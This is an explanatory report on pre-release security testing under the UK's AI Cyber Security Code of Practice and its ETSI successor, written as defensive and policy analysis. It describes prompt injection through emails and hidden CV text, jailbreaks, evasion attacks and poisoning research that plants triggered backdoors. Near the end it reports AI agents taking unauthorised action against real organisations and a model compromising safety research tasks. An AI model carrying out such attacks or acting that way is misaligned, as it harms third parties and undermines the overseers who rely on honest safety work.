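# Security testing of AI models before release under the UK's AI Cyber Security Code of Practice

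## What does the UK code require before an AI system is released?

The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published the *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* on 31 January 2025 as a voluntary set of security rules for organisations that build or use AI. The Code's thirteen principles cover an AI system from design to disposal, including staff training, record-keeping and the deletion of old models. Principle 9, "Conduct appropriate testing and evaluation", requires companies that follow the Code to test their models and systems for security before they reach customers or staff. It also requires organisations that install these systems to test them before putting them to use.

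This testing is part of a security assessment, the process of finding, testing, fixing and recording a system's security weaknesses. A common test is red teaming, in which people or programs act as attackers and try to make the system fail. AI systems need their own tests because some attacks on them have no close match in ordinary software. In data poisoning, an attacker slips malicious material into a model's training data. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in something the system will read. For example, an assistant that sorts a user's email may open a message that tells it to forward the whole inbox to a stranger.

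### Origins and scope

The Code is based on the *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, which the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on cyber security, published with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency in November 2023. Agencies from 18 countries endorsed the guidelines. DSIT reworked them into numbered provisions, each addressed to a particular kind of organisation, and sought comments on the draft from 15 May to 9 August 2024 in *A call for views on the cyber security of AI*.

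DSIT's case for stepping in was mostly that buyers did not know what security to ask for, and it rested largely on a survey of 350 businesses that had adopted AI or were considering it. Nearly half (47%) had no cyber security practices specific to AI, and another 13% were unsure. Asked whether they expected AI companies to build particular security features into their products, 39% said no and 33% did not know. The sample came from seven sectors and does not represent British business as a whole. There was less evidence of actual damage. A risk assessment for DSIT collected 22 examples of attacks on AI, but only a few were real incidents and the rest were demonstrations by researchers.

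The Code covers risks to AI systems. From the start, the UK government excluded "safety" and the cyber security risks that stem from AI. The Code therefore covers the risk of someone extracting patients' records from a hospital's chatbot, but not the risk of someone using a chatbot to write malware. DSIT rejected consultation respondents' requests for provisions on ethics, bias and safety as out of scope, so a system can satisfy Principle 9 and still give bad medical advice. Jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model ignore its safeguards (the measures meant to stop harmful or unauthorised behaviour), are harder to classify. A jailbreak fits the Code's definition of an adversarial attack, which covers specially crafted inputs that produce unintended outcomes, even when the harm the attacker intends is outside the Code's scope.

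The two roles that matter most for testing are the Developer, which creates or adapts an AI model or system, and the System Operator, which deploys one within an organisation's infrastructure. If a bank licenses a model from an AI company and builds it into its customer service, the AI company is the Developer and the bank is the System Operator. If the bank also retrains the model on its own correspondence, it becomes a Developer too. The draft Code defined Developers only as those who create a model or system. DSIT added "adapting" to reflect the market in open-source models, which many firms download and modify. The Code does not cover academics who build systems purely for research or, in most cases, vendors who sell models without developing or deploying them.

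In the Code's provisions, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. The Code is voluntary, so its requirements apply only to organisations that have chosen to follow it. DSIT expects those organisations to meet every requirement as a minimum.

### Principle 9 in draft and in final form

DSIT heavily rewrote Principle 9 after the consultation. The table shows the May 2024 draft beside the final text, along with the related provision on updates from Principle 11.

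| Subject | Draft, May 2024 | Final, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | 9.1: Developers shall release nothing that has not gone through testing in a security assessment | 9.1: the same duty, for whatever goes to System Operators or End-users |
| Working as intended | 9.2: Developers shall confirm this by testing | Removed |
| Testing around deployment | 9.2.1: Developers shall work closely with System Operators on testing after deployment | 9.2: System Operators shall test before deployment, with Developers' support |
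| Red teaming | 9.2.2: evaluations should include red teaming or other adversarial testing | Removed |
| Choice of testers | 9.2.3: testers should have suitable skills; "where possible", the evaluation should be independent and external | 9.2.1: Developers and System Operators should use independent testers with relevant technical skills |
| Benchmarking | 9.3: Developers should benchmark throughout development | Removed |
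| Sharing of findings | 9.4: Developers should share them with System Operators | 9.3: unchanged |
| Leaks through outputs | No provision | 9.4: Developers should check that outputs do not let users reconstruct non-public parts of the model or its training data |
| Influence through outputs | No provision | 9.4.1: Developers should check that outputs do not give users unintended influence over the system |
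| Major updates | 11.3: Developers should test them as new versions | 11.2: the same, now specifically for security |

The draft only recommended red teaming and benchmarking (running a model on a fixed set of tasks and comparing the scores), so a Developer could have skipped both and still met every requirement. Cutting them from the final text therefore changed no requirement, but it removed the government's stated view that a good evaluation includes an attack on the system.

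The draft placed three testing requirements on Developers. The final text has two, one requiring Developers to test before release and the other requiring System Operators to test before deployment. The second is a substantive addition because a model that does well in its developer's tests may be open to attack once a customer has connected it to a database or an email account. The final text also dropped the duty on Developers to help with testing after deployment. techUK, the UK technology trade association, had warned in its consultation response that this duty could become a heavy burden if it meant testing again for every customer.

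The final text strengthens the recommendation on independent testing by dropping "where possible" and extending it to System Operators. But it also drops "external", which arguably allows a separate team inside the same company to do the testing.

The two new checks on outputs come closest to describing particular attacks. Provision 9.4 concerns people who question a model repeatedly to work out what was in its training data or how its makers built it. Provision 9.4.1 is vaguer, and the Code gives no example of "unintended influence". One plausible example is a user who gets the model to write text that the surrounding software runs as a command.

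### The consultation and the case for a code

DSIT received 123 responses, about two thirds of them from organisations. The UK government's *Government response on AI cyber security* (2025) reports that 104 respondents answered the question on Principle 9. Of these, 88% supported including it, 7% did not, and 6% did not know (the figures are rounded). Fifty-six of the 104 added comments, which often raised the framing of the principle as a whole and changes to the provision on red teaming. DSIT counted a theme as coming up often if at least 15% of respondents to a question raised it.

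DSIT said it made the cuts because some respondents had found draft provision 9.2 and its sub-provisions too prescriptive or detailed, and because there was no agreed international framework for red teaming. It said it removed benchmarking because the provision was too "high-level". DSIT did not report how many respondents had objected, or who they were. The lack of a framework would be a strong argument against requiring red teaming, since nobody could be sure of having met the requirement. It is a weaker argument against the draft's actual wording, which recommended "red teaming or other adversarial testing" and left the method open. The 88% support was for the draft, which included red teaming, and no published figure shows how many respondents would have supported the shorter version.

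techUK (2024), which has more than 1,000 member companies, reported a more basic objection. Most of the members who contributed to its response saw no need for a new national code on the cyber security of AI. They wanted the government to encourage the use of existing standards, such as ISO/IEC 27001 on information security and the frameworks of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and to add AI-specific controls where those fell short. They also argued that a code of practice gives recommendations, and that one full of "shall" provisions is effectively a standard written without the procedures that standards bodies follow. They broadly supported Principle 9 itself, but noted a large shortage of people with the skills to do the testing.

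Some of techUK's members doubted that a voluntary code would have "enough teeth" to influence the organisations that most needed guidance, and hoped future regulation would include its principles. In the wider consultation, 116 respondents answered a question about DSIT's overall plan for a voluntary code followed by an international standard, and 80% agreed with it while 11% disagreed. Among those who disagreed and gave reasons, some thought a new standard was unnecessary and others wanted mandatory rules immediately. BCS (2024), the professional body for computing, agreed with the main principles.

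The UK government argued that a code would help buyers know what to expect of AI companies, give testing and certification firms something to check products against, and let careful suppliers compete on security. It held back from regulation because it first wanted to understand the evidence better and build agreement with other countries. It also declined to set up a certification scheme, which it thought industry should lead. The argument about buyers is the most persuasive, because most businesses surveyed had no particular expectations of AI suppliers or were unsure, even though ISO/IEC 27001 was already available to them. techUK's members questioned whether a voluntary document would reach such businesses any better, and the consultation produced no evidence either way.

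### What the wording allows

A Developer can satisfy 9.1 by writing its own tests, having its own staff run them on its own model, and filing the results as a security assessment. The Code doesn't set a minimum number of attacks, list which attacks to try, or fix an attack success rate (the share of attempted attacks that achieve their goal) above which the Developer must delay release. Its glossary defines "risk assessment" and "threat modelling" but not "security assessment". Read literally, 9.1 requires only that testing took place, so a Developer can still release a model that performed badly. Under 9.2, the Developer must also give System Operators some support with their own tests, but the Code doesn't specify what kind or how much.

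Requirements elsewhere in the Code narrow this gap a little:

- Under 2.2, Developers and System Operators have to design and build their systems to withstand adversarial attacks. This is the nearest thing to a required result, but it comes without a level, and 3.4 accepts that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems whatever the controls.
- Under 3.1, they have to analyse the threats to their systems. Covering attacks specific to AI, such as data poisoning, is only a recommendation.
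- Under 3.2, a Developer that identifies a threat it cannot resolve has to tell System Operators about it.

The last of these duties does the most to make up for a weakness in Principle 9, where sharing test results is recommended ("should") but not required. A Developer that keeps its test report to itself must still disclose any threat it knows of and cannot remove. But the duty covers only threats the Developer knows about, so a shallow test leaves it with less to disclose.

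Leaving so much open is defensible, because the Code applies to every kind of AI, from a model that flags suspicious card payments to a general-purpose chatbot, and no single test would suit them all. DSIT repeatedly said it had made edits to avoid being prescriptive, and it moved practical detail into a separate implementation guide. The word "appropriate" in the title of Principle 9 presumably means that riskier systems need harder tests, but no provision makes this explicit. techUK had asked for a similar approach, in which organisations could apply the Code according to the risk of each product instead of meeting one set of requirements for every feature that uses machine learning.

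The code's wording on updates is also vague. Models often change after release, so a test of an earlier version may reveal little about the current one. Provision 11.2 recommends that Developers treat a major update as a new version and test its security again. techUK pointed out that the draft did not explain what made an update "major" or who would monitor this, and the final text does not either. Provision 3.1.1 is stricter in that it requires organisations to review the threats again whenever a setting is added or changed. An organisation may therefore have to reconsider how attackers could exploit a change, but not have to test whether they can.

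### From the Code to a European standard

DSIT always intended the Code to be a first step, and took the text to the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI). The UK government chose this standards body because industry plays a large part in it, its standards are free, and its process is usually fast. One techUK member thought the choice was a mistake because, in their view, the United States and China were very unlikely to accept a standard from a European organisation.

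ETSI published the first result, the technical specification *TS 104 223*, in April 2025, less than three months after the Code. NCSC's *Cyber Security of AI Code of Practice and Technical Standard*, a set of presentation slides, describes the next stage as further consultation with other standards bodies to turn the specification into a full European Standard in line with the EU's AI Act. ETSI adopted that standard, EN 304 223, on 8 December 2025 and announced it on 14 January 2026.

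ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), the text of EN 304 223, repeats the six provisions of the Code's Principle 9 almost word for word, renumbered 5.2.5-1 to 5.2.5-4.1, and adds no testing method or pass mark. It also keeps the recommendation on major updates, still without defining "major". It expands the definition of System Operators to include those who maintain a system as well as those who deploy it, and adds notes on how the Code's roles relate to those in the AI Act.

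National standards organisations had until 30 September 2026 to adopt EN 304 223 and withdraw any standard that conflicted with it. The Estonian edition, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), took effect on 31 December 2025. Slovenia followed within days, according to iTeh Standards' *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2026). Adoption puts the document in a country's catalogue of standards, where buyers can cite it in contracts, but does not oblige any company to comply.

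ETSI describes a separate document, TS 104 216, as guidance on evaluating and validating AI systems against the standard, EN 304 223. It could matter a good deal for Principle 9, because the standard does not specify what evidence an assessor should accept that a model has gone through "a security assessment process". But EN 304 223 lists TS 104 216 only as an informative reference, so an organisation can conform to the standard without using it. In January 2026 WiredGov, a site that carries government announcements, reported that TS 104 216 was still in development and that the UK Code would "soon be updated" to match the European standard. In March 2026 the government's website still had the January 2025 text of the Code.

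The Code is voluntary, but public purchasing could give it more force, since a government department can refuse to buy from a supplier that does not follow it. Some respondents to the consultation proposed this, and others wanted a certification scheme to prove adherence. The UK government replied that it was working with colleagues on procurement to keep the work aligned and talking to certification firms about the future standard. It did not commit to making the Code a condition of any contract.

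## How is an AI system tested for security?

The Code requires a security assessment but does not prescribe a method, so organisations have to find one elsewhere. The *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, by Sotiropoulos, a security architect at the technology company Kainos, is the nearest thing to official instructions. DSIT commissioned it to accompany the Code. The guide applies each provision to four imaginary products: a chatbot built on another company's large language model (LLM, a model trained on huge amounts of text to understand and produce language), a fraud-detection system, a commercial LLM, and an LLM that a small organisation releases openly. Organisations may meet the provisions in other ways. The guide does not cover how to verify compliance, which Sotiropoulos leaves to standards bodies and certification firms.

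### The steps of an assessment

An assessment starts with a threat model, a list of who might attack the system, how, and why. Sotiropoulos recommends mapping how data moves through the system, then recording how likely each threat is and how much harm it could do. The map should include features that nobody plans to use. If a company needs a model only for text but the model also accepts images, an attacker might send it an image.

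Microsoft's in-house red team had completed more than 80 operations by October 2024. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) explains that the team describes each attack by the system, the attacker, the techniques, the weakness and the impact. The team starts with the impact and works backwards to the routes an attacker could take, because testers who start from a favourite technique may find flaws that matter little. The same LLM poses a much greater risk when it summarises patients' records than when it helps with creative writing. The team also considers what the model can do. A small model that cannot read encoded text will not follow instructions hidden in it, so testing for that would waste effort.

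The threat model sets the scope of the test and the choice of attacks. These are the main types:

| Attack | What the attacker does | Typical target |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | Words a request so that the model ignores its safeguards | A chatbot or other LLM |
| Indirect prompt injection | Hides instructions in a document, email or web page that the system reads | An assistant that handles other people's files |
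| Evasion | Alters an input so that the model misjudges it | A fraud detector or image classifier |
| Training-data extraction | Questions a model until it reveals material it was trained on | A model trained on private data |
| Model extraction | Collects a model's answers and uses them to build a copy | A commercial model offered online |
| Poisoning | Slips malicious material into the training data | A model trained on public or bought-in data |

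Poisoning is the hardest of these attacks to test for because it happens before the model is finished, while the others can be tried on the finished product.

How testers run an attack depends on what they know. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence; Security Testing of AI* (2024), a technical report on machine-learning components, separates attacks that need full knowledge of a model from those that need none. A simple full-knowledge attack is the fast gradient sign method, which alters an input x as follows:

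x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y))

Here y is the correct answer, J measures the model's error, and ε is a small number. For an image, the gradient ∇ₓ J shows whether making each pixel lighter or darker would increase the error. The method changes every pixel's brightness by ε in the direction that increases the error, so the picture looks the same to a person but the model may misclassify it. Testers without access to the model's internals can estimate the gradient from its outputs, search by trial and error, or train a substitute model and attack that, since an input that fools one model often fools another.

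Bullwinkel and colleagues found that simple attacks often worked as well as gradient-based ones, which need a lot of computing power and usually require access that commercial products don't provide. One model that accepted text and images usually refused harmful requests typed as text, but often complied when the testers wrote the instructions on an image. ETSI's catalogue is less useful for testing these attacks because its techniques mostly come from image recognition, and it lists none for prompt injection. For chatbots, Sotiropoulos instead relies on the Top 10 for LLM applications, a list of common risks from the Open Web Application Security Project (OWASP).

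Testers then have to decide whether each attack worked. This is harder than with ordinary software because nobody knows all of an AI system's correct outputs in advance, which is called the test oracle problem. According to ETSI, testers can give the same input to a second system and investigate any disagreement, though the second system may be the one that is wrong. They can also use a known relationship between inputs. For example, if a fraud detector should ignore customers' names, it fails the test if changing only the name on a payment changes the verdict, even if nobody knows whether the payment was fraudulent. Testers also have to make sure that the system was not designed to recognise the test inputs and treat them specially.

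Testers also need a rule for when to stop. ETSI describes measures of how much of a neural network the tests have exercised, such as the share of its artificial neurons they activate, but warns that these measures are not enough on their own. It also describes measures of robustness, such as how much an input can change before the model's answer changes. A tester could set a minimum level of robustness in advance and stop once the model reaches it. But robustness may be infeasible to calculate for large networks, and it is not obvious what counts as a small change to a sentence. Many tests of LLMs probably end when time or money runs out.

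Developers then fix the weaknesses that testing found. At Microsoft, the red team leaves this to product teams. Sotiropoulos recommends pairing each safeguard with a test of whether it works and automating tests as part of software development. Automated tests take little effort to rerun, but repeating the old attacks shows only that the fix stops those attacks.

Finally, the Developer should report its findings to the System Operator as specifically as possible. In the guide's fraud example, the Developer reports that the system catches fewer evasion attacks when a payment goes to a vendor the customer has already used legitimately. A bank could then add its own checks on such payments.

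### Penetration tests, benchmarks and red teaming

A penetration test is an authorised attack, within an agreed scope, on an application and its infrastructure. It can find an exposed database or an outdated software library, which a test of the model alone would miss. A benchmark suite is easy to repeat and shows whether an update has made a model worse, but it covers only the problems its makers thought of. Red teamers can change tactics as they learn how a system behaves, and so find weaknesses that nobody had listed. Their results are harder to compare, because another team might have tried different attacks.

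Testers may need to combine these skills, as a Microsoft team did in one operation. The team first used prompts to discover functions inside an application, then used an indirect prompt injection to produce a script that called them, and ran the script to extract users' private data. Neither a benchmark of the model nor a penetration test that left the model out would have revealed this route.

The terms "penetration testing" and "red teaming" overlap, however. Sotiropoulos mostly uses the first for whole systems and the second for models, whereas Microsoft's team red-teams complete products. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, which the guide lists as a reference for Principle 9, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) found significant uncertainty about what red teaming means. A buyer told that a product has been red-teamed therefore still needs to ask what the team attacked. Microsoft's team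 also looks for harmful content such as hate speech, including content that ordinary users come across by accident, and much of that is outside the Code's scope.

### A chatbot that accepts PDFs

Sotiropoulos's chatbot uses an outside company's LLM over the internet. In one version, an employer uses it for hiring, and it accepts PDF files, presumably CVs. The guide rates indirect prompt injection as a high risk in this version but a low risk when the chatbot summarises internal documents. The guide doesn't explain the difference, but a likely reason is that CVs come from strangers.

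The guide names PDF uploads as the route to test but does not set out individual tests. A reasonable assessment might go like this:

1. The testers write down the threat. An applicant hides instructions in a CV to get a better rating or to obtain other applicants' details. The attack can work because LLMs often struggle to separate their operator's instructions from the text they are processing.
2. They set the scope, which includes the upload page, the software that turns PDFs into text, and any tools the chatbot can use, such as email. They cannot inspect the outside company's model, so they have to judge it by its answers.
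3. They prepare pairs of CVs that are identical except that one contains a hidden instruction with a harmless effect, such as adding an odd word to the summary. They vary the wording and position of the instruction.
4. They upload each file several times, because an LLM can answer the same input differently, and count how often the odd word appears. Scoring is easy here because the testers know what they told the chatbot to do.
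5. The chatbot's developers strengthen its safeguards, and the testers try again with both the old files and new ones.

Sotiropoulos suggests checking inputs and limiting what the chatbot can do. In one of the guide's examples, developers switch off the chatbot's email function after an attacker abuses it through prompt injection. This is more reliable than a filter because a chatbot that cannot send email cannot leak data by email, even if an injection succeeds. The guide also calls for testing the application's ordinary security, testing whether the chatbot's answers reveal its hidden instructions, and adding PDF injection to the annual penetration test.

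If the chatbot is still vulnerable, the Developer must warn System Operators under provision 3.2, so that they can check incoming PDFs themselves. An employer that built the chatbot for its own use is both Developer and System Operator, so one of its teams may only have to warn another.

The guide's other products need different tests. Its fraud detector handles transactions, so the main concern is evasion, and testers invent payment patterns designed to look legitimate. They also check whether the detector's outputs reveal too much about how it makes decisions. One remedy is to show users a broad risk category instead of an exact score. The commercial LLM is harder to test because its provider does not know everything that customers will connect to it. Sotiropoulos recommends red teaming by people from several disciplines, covering jailbreaks, extraction and leaks of memorised training data.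 The recommended tests also cover bias and ethical violations, which go beyond the Code's security requirements.

### Components made by others

Few organisations build every part of an AI system themselves. Under provision 2.4, a Developer or System Operator that uses an outside component must do due diligence and assess the component's AI-specific security risks. Sotiropoulos recommends using only approved sources, recording each component's version and history, and keeping approved models in an internal store that supplies all live systems.

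Provision 7.2 allows System Operators to use a model with almost no documentation if they can justify the decision in writing, and 7.2.1 requires a risk assessment and mitigating controls. In the guide's example, the fraud-detection company finds a model on a public hub, a website where people share models. The model raises fewer false alarms than any rival, but it has no documentation and its developer cannot provide more details. The company records how it compared the alternatives and adopts the model because fewer false alarms will help it compete. This is a generous reading of 7.2, because the Code's own example of a justification is that no other supplier exists, and this company had several to choose from. If a commercial advantage is enough to justify using such a model, most of the protection has to come from the controls.

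The company scans the model for serialisation attacks, in which someone hides code in a model file so that it runs when the file is loaded. It hires former members of the team that built the model to help test its robustness against adversarial inputs. It then introduces the model in stages, starting with low-risk cases and watching for anomalies. The company explains the choice and its risks to customers in the trial, as 7.2.2 requires, and invites them to report suspicious behaviour.

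Provision 7.3 also applies to well-documented models. It requires Developers and System Operators to "re-run evaluations on released models that they intend on using", but the Code does not specify which evaluations or require that they concern security. The guide weakens the requirement further by letting the chatbot's makers consult the LLM provider's evaluations instead of running their own, which is hard to reconcile with the word "re-run".

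Under 8.1.2, Developers must also publish cryptographic hashes for model components that they make available to others. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file, and any change to the file almost certainly produces a different hash. A company that downloads a model can calculate the hash itself and compare it with the published one. Sotiropoulos suggests publishing the hash in several places, because an attacker who replaces the file on a hub could also replace a hash published only there.

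A matching hash shows that the file is the one the Developer released, but the file may be unsafe. If the Developer unknowingly trained the model on poisoned data, the poisoned model's hash will still match.

### Backdoors that tests can miss

Poisoning can plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. For example, a fraud detector might work normally but approve any payment whose reference contains a certain phrase. A file scan will not find the backdoor because it is spread through the model's numerical weights, not stored in separate code. Ordinary tests will also miss it unless they happen to include the phrase. If the trigger were a sequence of five words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there would be 10²⁰ possibilities, and testing a million a second would take about three million years. Researchers are working on better ways to search.

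Attackers may need very little poisoned data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports a study by AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. The documents were meant to teach the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. A hundred documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every size, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training data.

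The researchers found the same pattern when they fine-tuned existing models (trained them further on a smaller dataset). The backdoor made these models comply with harmful requests they would otherwise refuse. The number of poisoned examples largely determined whether the attack worked, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000. Without the trigger, the models behaved normally.

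These results are evidence against the idea that a huge dataset dilutes a small amount of poison, but they do not show that an attacker could plant a backdoor in a commercial chatbot. Souly and colleagues studied only a few simple behaviours and did not test whether backdoors planted early survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In one set of experiments, further training on clean data gradually weakened the backdoor.

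Clean data can also make a backdoor stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a small LLM to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A fresh copy of the model fine-tuned on these lists, which contained no German, never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 clean lists that the original model had written for other users, the new model answered in German to 72.0% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. Training for just as long on only the first 5,000 lists did not have this effect.

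Other experiments gave similar results:

| Hidden behaviour | Trigger | Poisoned data alone | With clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing like someone from the 19th century | The name Michael | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Giving misaligned (broadly harmful) answers | An instruction to focus on passing a grading script | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Misreading handwritten digits as 7 | A white patch on the image | 9.8% | 60.5% |

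The likely explanation is that the task and the trigger always appear together in the poisoned data, so training has no reason to link the behaviour to the trigger in particular. Clean examples of the same task without the trigger supply the contrast. Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple model, in which L is the strength of the behaviour when the trigger is present:

L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + qn))

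p is the number of poisoned examples, n is the number of clean ones, and q measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one. The constant a represents how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task, and c, which is much larger, represents how strongly it resists linking the behaviour to the trigger. With the researchers' illustrative values (a = 50, c = 1,500), 5,000 poisoned examples alone give an L of about 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to about 76%. The formula does not cover every case, since one LLM learned the German backdoor without clean data once it had at least 50,000 poisoned examples.

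A Developer might check an outside dataset by training a trial model on it, find nothing wrong, and then unknowingly create a backdoor by combining the dataset with its own clean data. Testing the final model, after the data is combined, at least examines the model that will be released, though the tester still has to find the trigger. How far the result applies to the largest systems is unknown, because Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned small models on data they had constructed themselves.

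Provision 8.2 of the Code requires Developers to document where their public training data came from and how they used it, because the UK government accepts that they will probably discover poisoned data only after training, "if at all". The Code also recommends recording the web address and the time of collection. If someone later reports that attackers tampered with a website, a Developer can then check whether its model was trained on the affected pages.

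## Who does the testing, and what is the AI Security Institute's part?

A Developer can use its own staff for all the testing the Code requires of it, because provision 9.2.1 only recommends independent testers. The main argument for using independent testers is that in-house testers have a conflict of interest. They work for the company that wants to release the product, and a serious flaw may delay the launch.

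Sotiropoulos warns that organisations without independent testing may overlook weaknesses that take specialist knowledge to find. For example, a retailer's security staff may be good at protecting databases but have never attacked an LLM. People who built a system also tend to test it for the problems they considered when designing it, and an outsider may think of others.

An outside tester can also put competing products through the same test. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each of four leading models reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack in the test, and FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak (one that works on many different requests) for either at under about $14,000. It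 jailbroke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the estimated costs for the four models differed more than a hundredfold. A buyer could hardly make this comparison from four companies' separate reports. Other testers may still succeed where FAR.AI failed. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, someone has used a jailbreak to get help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol.

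Some advocates of independent testing also sell it. HackerOne, a company that connects organisations with outside security researchers, argued for such testing in DSIT's consultation. Booth and Woolslayer, writing for HackerOne in *The UK's AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, overstate 9.2.1 by saying that the Code requires independent validation. They then offer the company's services for meeting 9.1 and 9.2.1.

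Sotiropoulos suggests testers for each of the guide's four products:

| Product | Suggested testers | What they test |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot built on another company's LLM | Accredited external penetration testers | The application and its connections to other software, including OWASP's top 10 LLM risks |
| Fraud detector | The same | The same, plus relevant attacks from OWASP's AI Exchange, a wider catalogue |
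| Commercial LLM | Penetration testers and "reputable" red-teamers | The platform and the model |
| LLM released openly by a small organisation | Volunteers from the open-source community, and paid experts if affordable | The model |

The guide's references include CHECK, the NCSC's scheme for approving penetration testing companies. The guide names no equivalent for red-teamers, so buyers have to judge for themselves which ones are reputable.

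Volunteers cost little and can examine an open model's weights, whereas outside testers of commercial models usually have no access to the weights. But volunteers choose what to test and when to stop. They also need access before the general release, because a developer cannot recall copies people have already downloaded. Sotiropoulos suggests inviting the community to test early-access versions and publishing a summary of the findings with the model.

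### Cost, skills and access

Of the 65 organisations that answered a consultation question about whether implementing the Code would have financial or other effects on them, 62% expected that it would. Very few gave figures, so it is unknown how much of the cost would come from testing. The UK government replied that good security costs less than a successful attack. That argument is persuasive for a bank, but less so for a small charity with a chatbot, which may never suffer a serious attack but would have to pay the testers anyway.

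Respondents also worried about a shortage of skilled people, as techUK had, and many wanted the government to invest in training. DSIT studied the market and reported that a significant number of firms offered services related to the Code. It did not say in its response how many could test an AI model.

Skilled testers still need access, but a company may not want outsiders to see its training data or its chatbot's hidden instructions, which could help competitors and attackers. The less the testers can see, the more they have to rely on trial and error. A confidentiality agreement can ease the company's fears, but it may prevent the testers from warning others about what they find.

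Researchers who test a system without being hired to do so also face a legal risk, because the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes unauthorised access to a computer an offence, and a good motive is not in itself a defence. A company can reduce this risk by publishing a policy that tells researchers what they may test and how to report flaws. Booth and Woolslayer point out that the Code requires organisations to have a disclosure process of this kind (provision 6.4). This requirement is stricter than the Code's position on hiring outside testers.

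Anthropic has opened a programme on HackerOne where researchers can report possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. But Anthropic notes that there is no agreed way to describe how severe a jailbreak is, so a researcher and a company may disagree about whether a report matters. AI Frontiers argues that developers need effective reporting channels before and after release because they cannot find every flaw themselves.

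The UK government wants independent testing to become a larger and more professional industry. Its 2025 roadmap for third-party AI assurance (independent checking of AI systems) estimated that the sector could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030, with the right support. The government's plans include an £11 million fund for new assurance methods. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) puts the sector's current contribution at just over £1 billion a year. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) help set requirements for testing firms, and that the UK Accreditation Service certify the firms that meet them. Certification would give buyers a more reliable guide than a tester's reputation, but helping to set the requirements would take AISI beyond its present remit.

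### What AISI does

AISI is a government research body within DSIT. The UK government announced it as the AI Safety Institute at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The government originally described its functions as evaluating advanced AI systems, driving basic safety research and helping others exchange information. A footnote to Principle 9 in the draft Code referred readers to AISI for the testing of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. Most organisations that follow the Code will therefore probably never deal with AISI directly, though they may build products on models it has tested.

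They can also use Inspect, a free tool for testing LLMs that AISI released in April 2024 and that Sotiropoulos lists among the guide's resources. Inspect can give a model tools to use, hold conversations of several turns and have another model grade the answers. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, several other countries' institutes and independent evaluators use it. In 2026 AISI also released optstop, which helps testers decide when to stop, at least for tests that produce a score. It continues a test where the results are still uncertain and ends it where they are precise or stable.

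AISI's capability tests measure what harm a model could help someone do. In one type of test, a model tries to carry out a multi-step cyberattack on a simulated network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of these simulations. Such results are outside the Code's scope because they concern attacks made with AI.

AISI's safeguard tests check whether an attacker can get past the measures meant to prevent misuse. They overlap with the Code, which covers jailbreaks. But the tests AISI has publicised with OpenAI and Anthropic mostly concern biological and cyber misuse, while a firm following the Code may worry more about prompt injection, such as an email that makes its assistant leak files. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* notes that Mythos 5 and its safeguards were less effective at blocking prompt injection.

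### How a pre-release test works

AISI had begun testing models before release by February 2024. Each test depends on an agreement with the developer, which provides the model, though the version may not be final. In November 2025, for example, AISI described tests on a pre-release snapshot of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. For a safeguard test, the developer may also supply a list of requests that the model should refuse. AISI's red-teamers then try to get the model to comply, and tell the developer what worked. In 2025, AISI red-teamed biological safeguards with OpenAI and Anthropic and found dozens of vulnerabilities, including new universal jailbreaks. AISI reports that its work with developers led to fixes.

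No UK law sets a minimum period for these tests, so the time available presumably depends on the developer's release plans. Some results appear on AISI's website and others in the developer's system card, a document about a model's abilities, risks and tests. Anthropic's card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 included an unflattering AISI result. According to Simula, AISI found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing this, but outsiders cannot tell whether other findings remained private.

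Testing can also be dangerous. In 2026 AISI disclosed that AI agents in a routine cyber test had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. It later examined why Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack, which reaches its target through software or suppliers that the target relies on. AISI has since tightened the security of its tests, though it says work remains. Developers now have to consider this record when they decide whether to share an unreleased model.

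The developer also decides whether to release the model after the tests. AISI is not a regulator, so a bad result in its tests does not block a release.

### Results of recent safeguard tests

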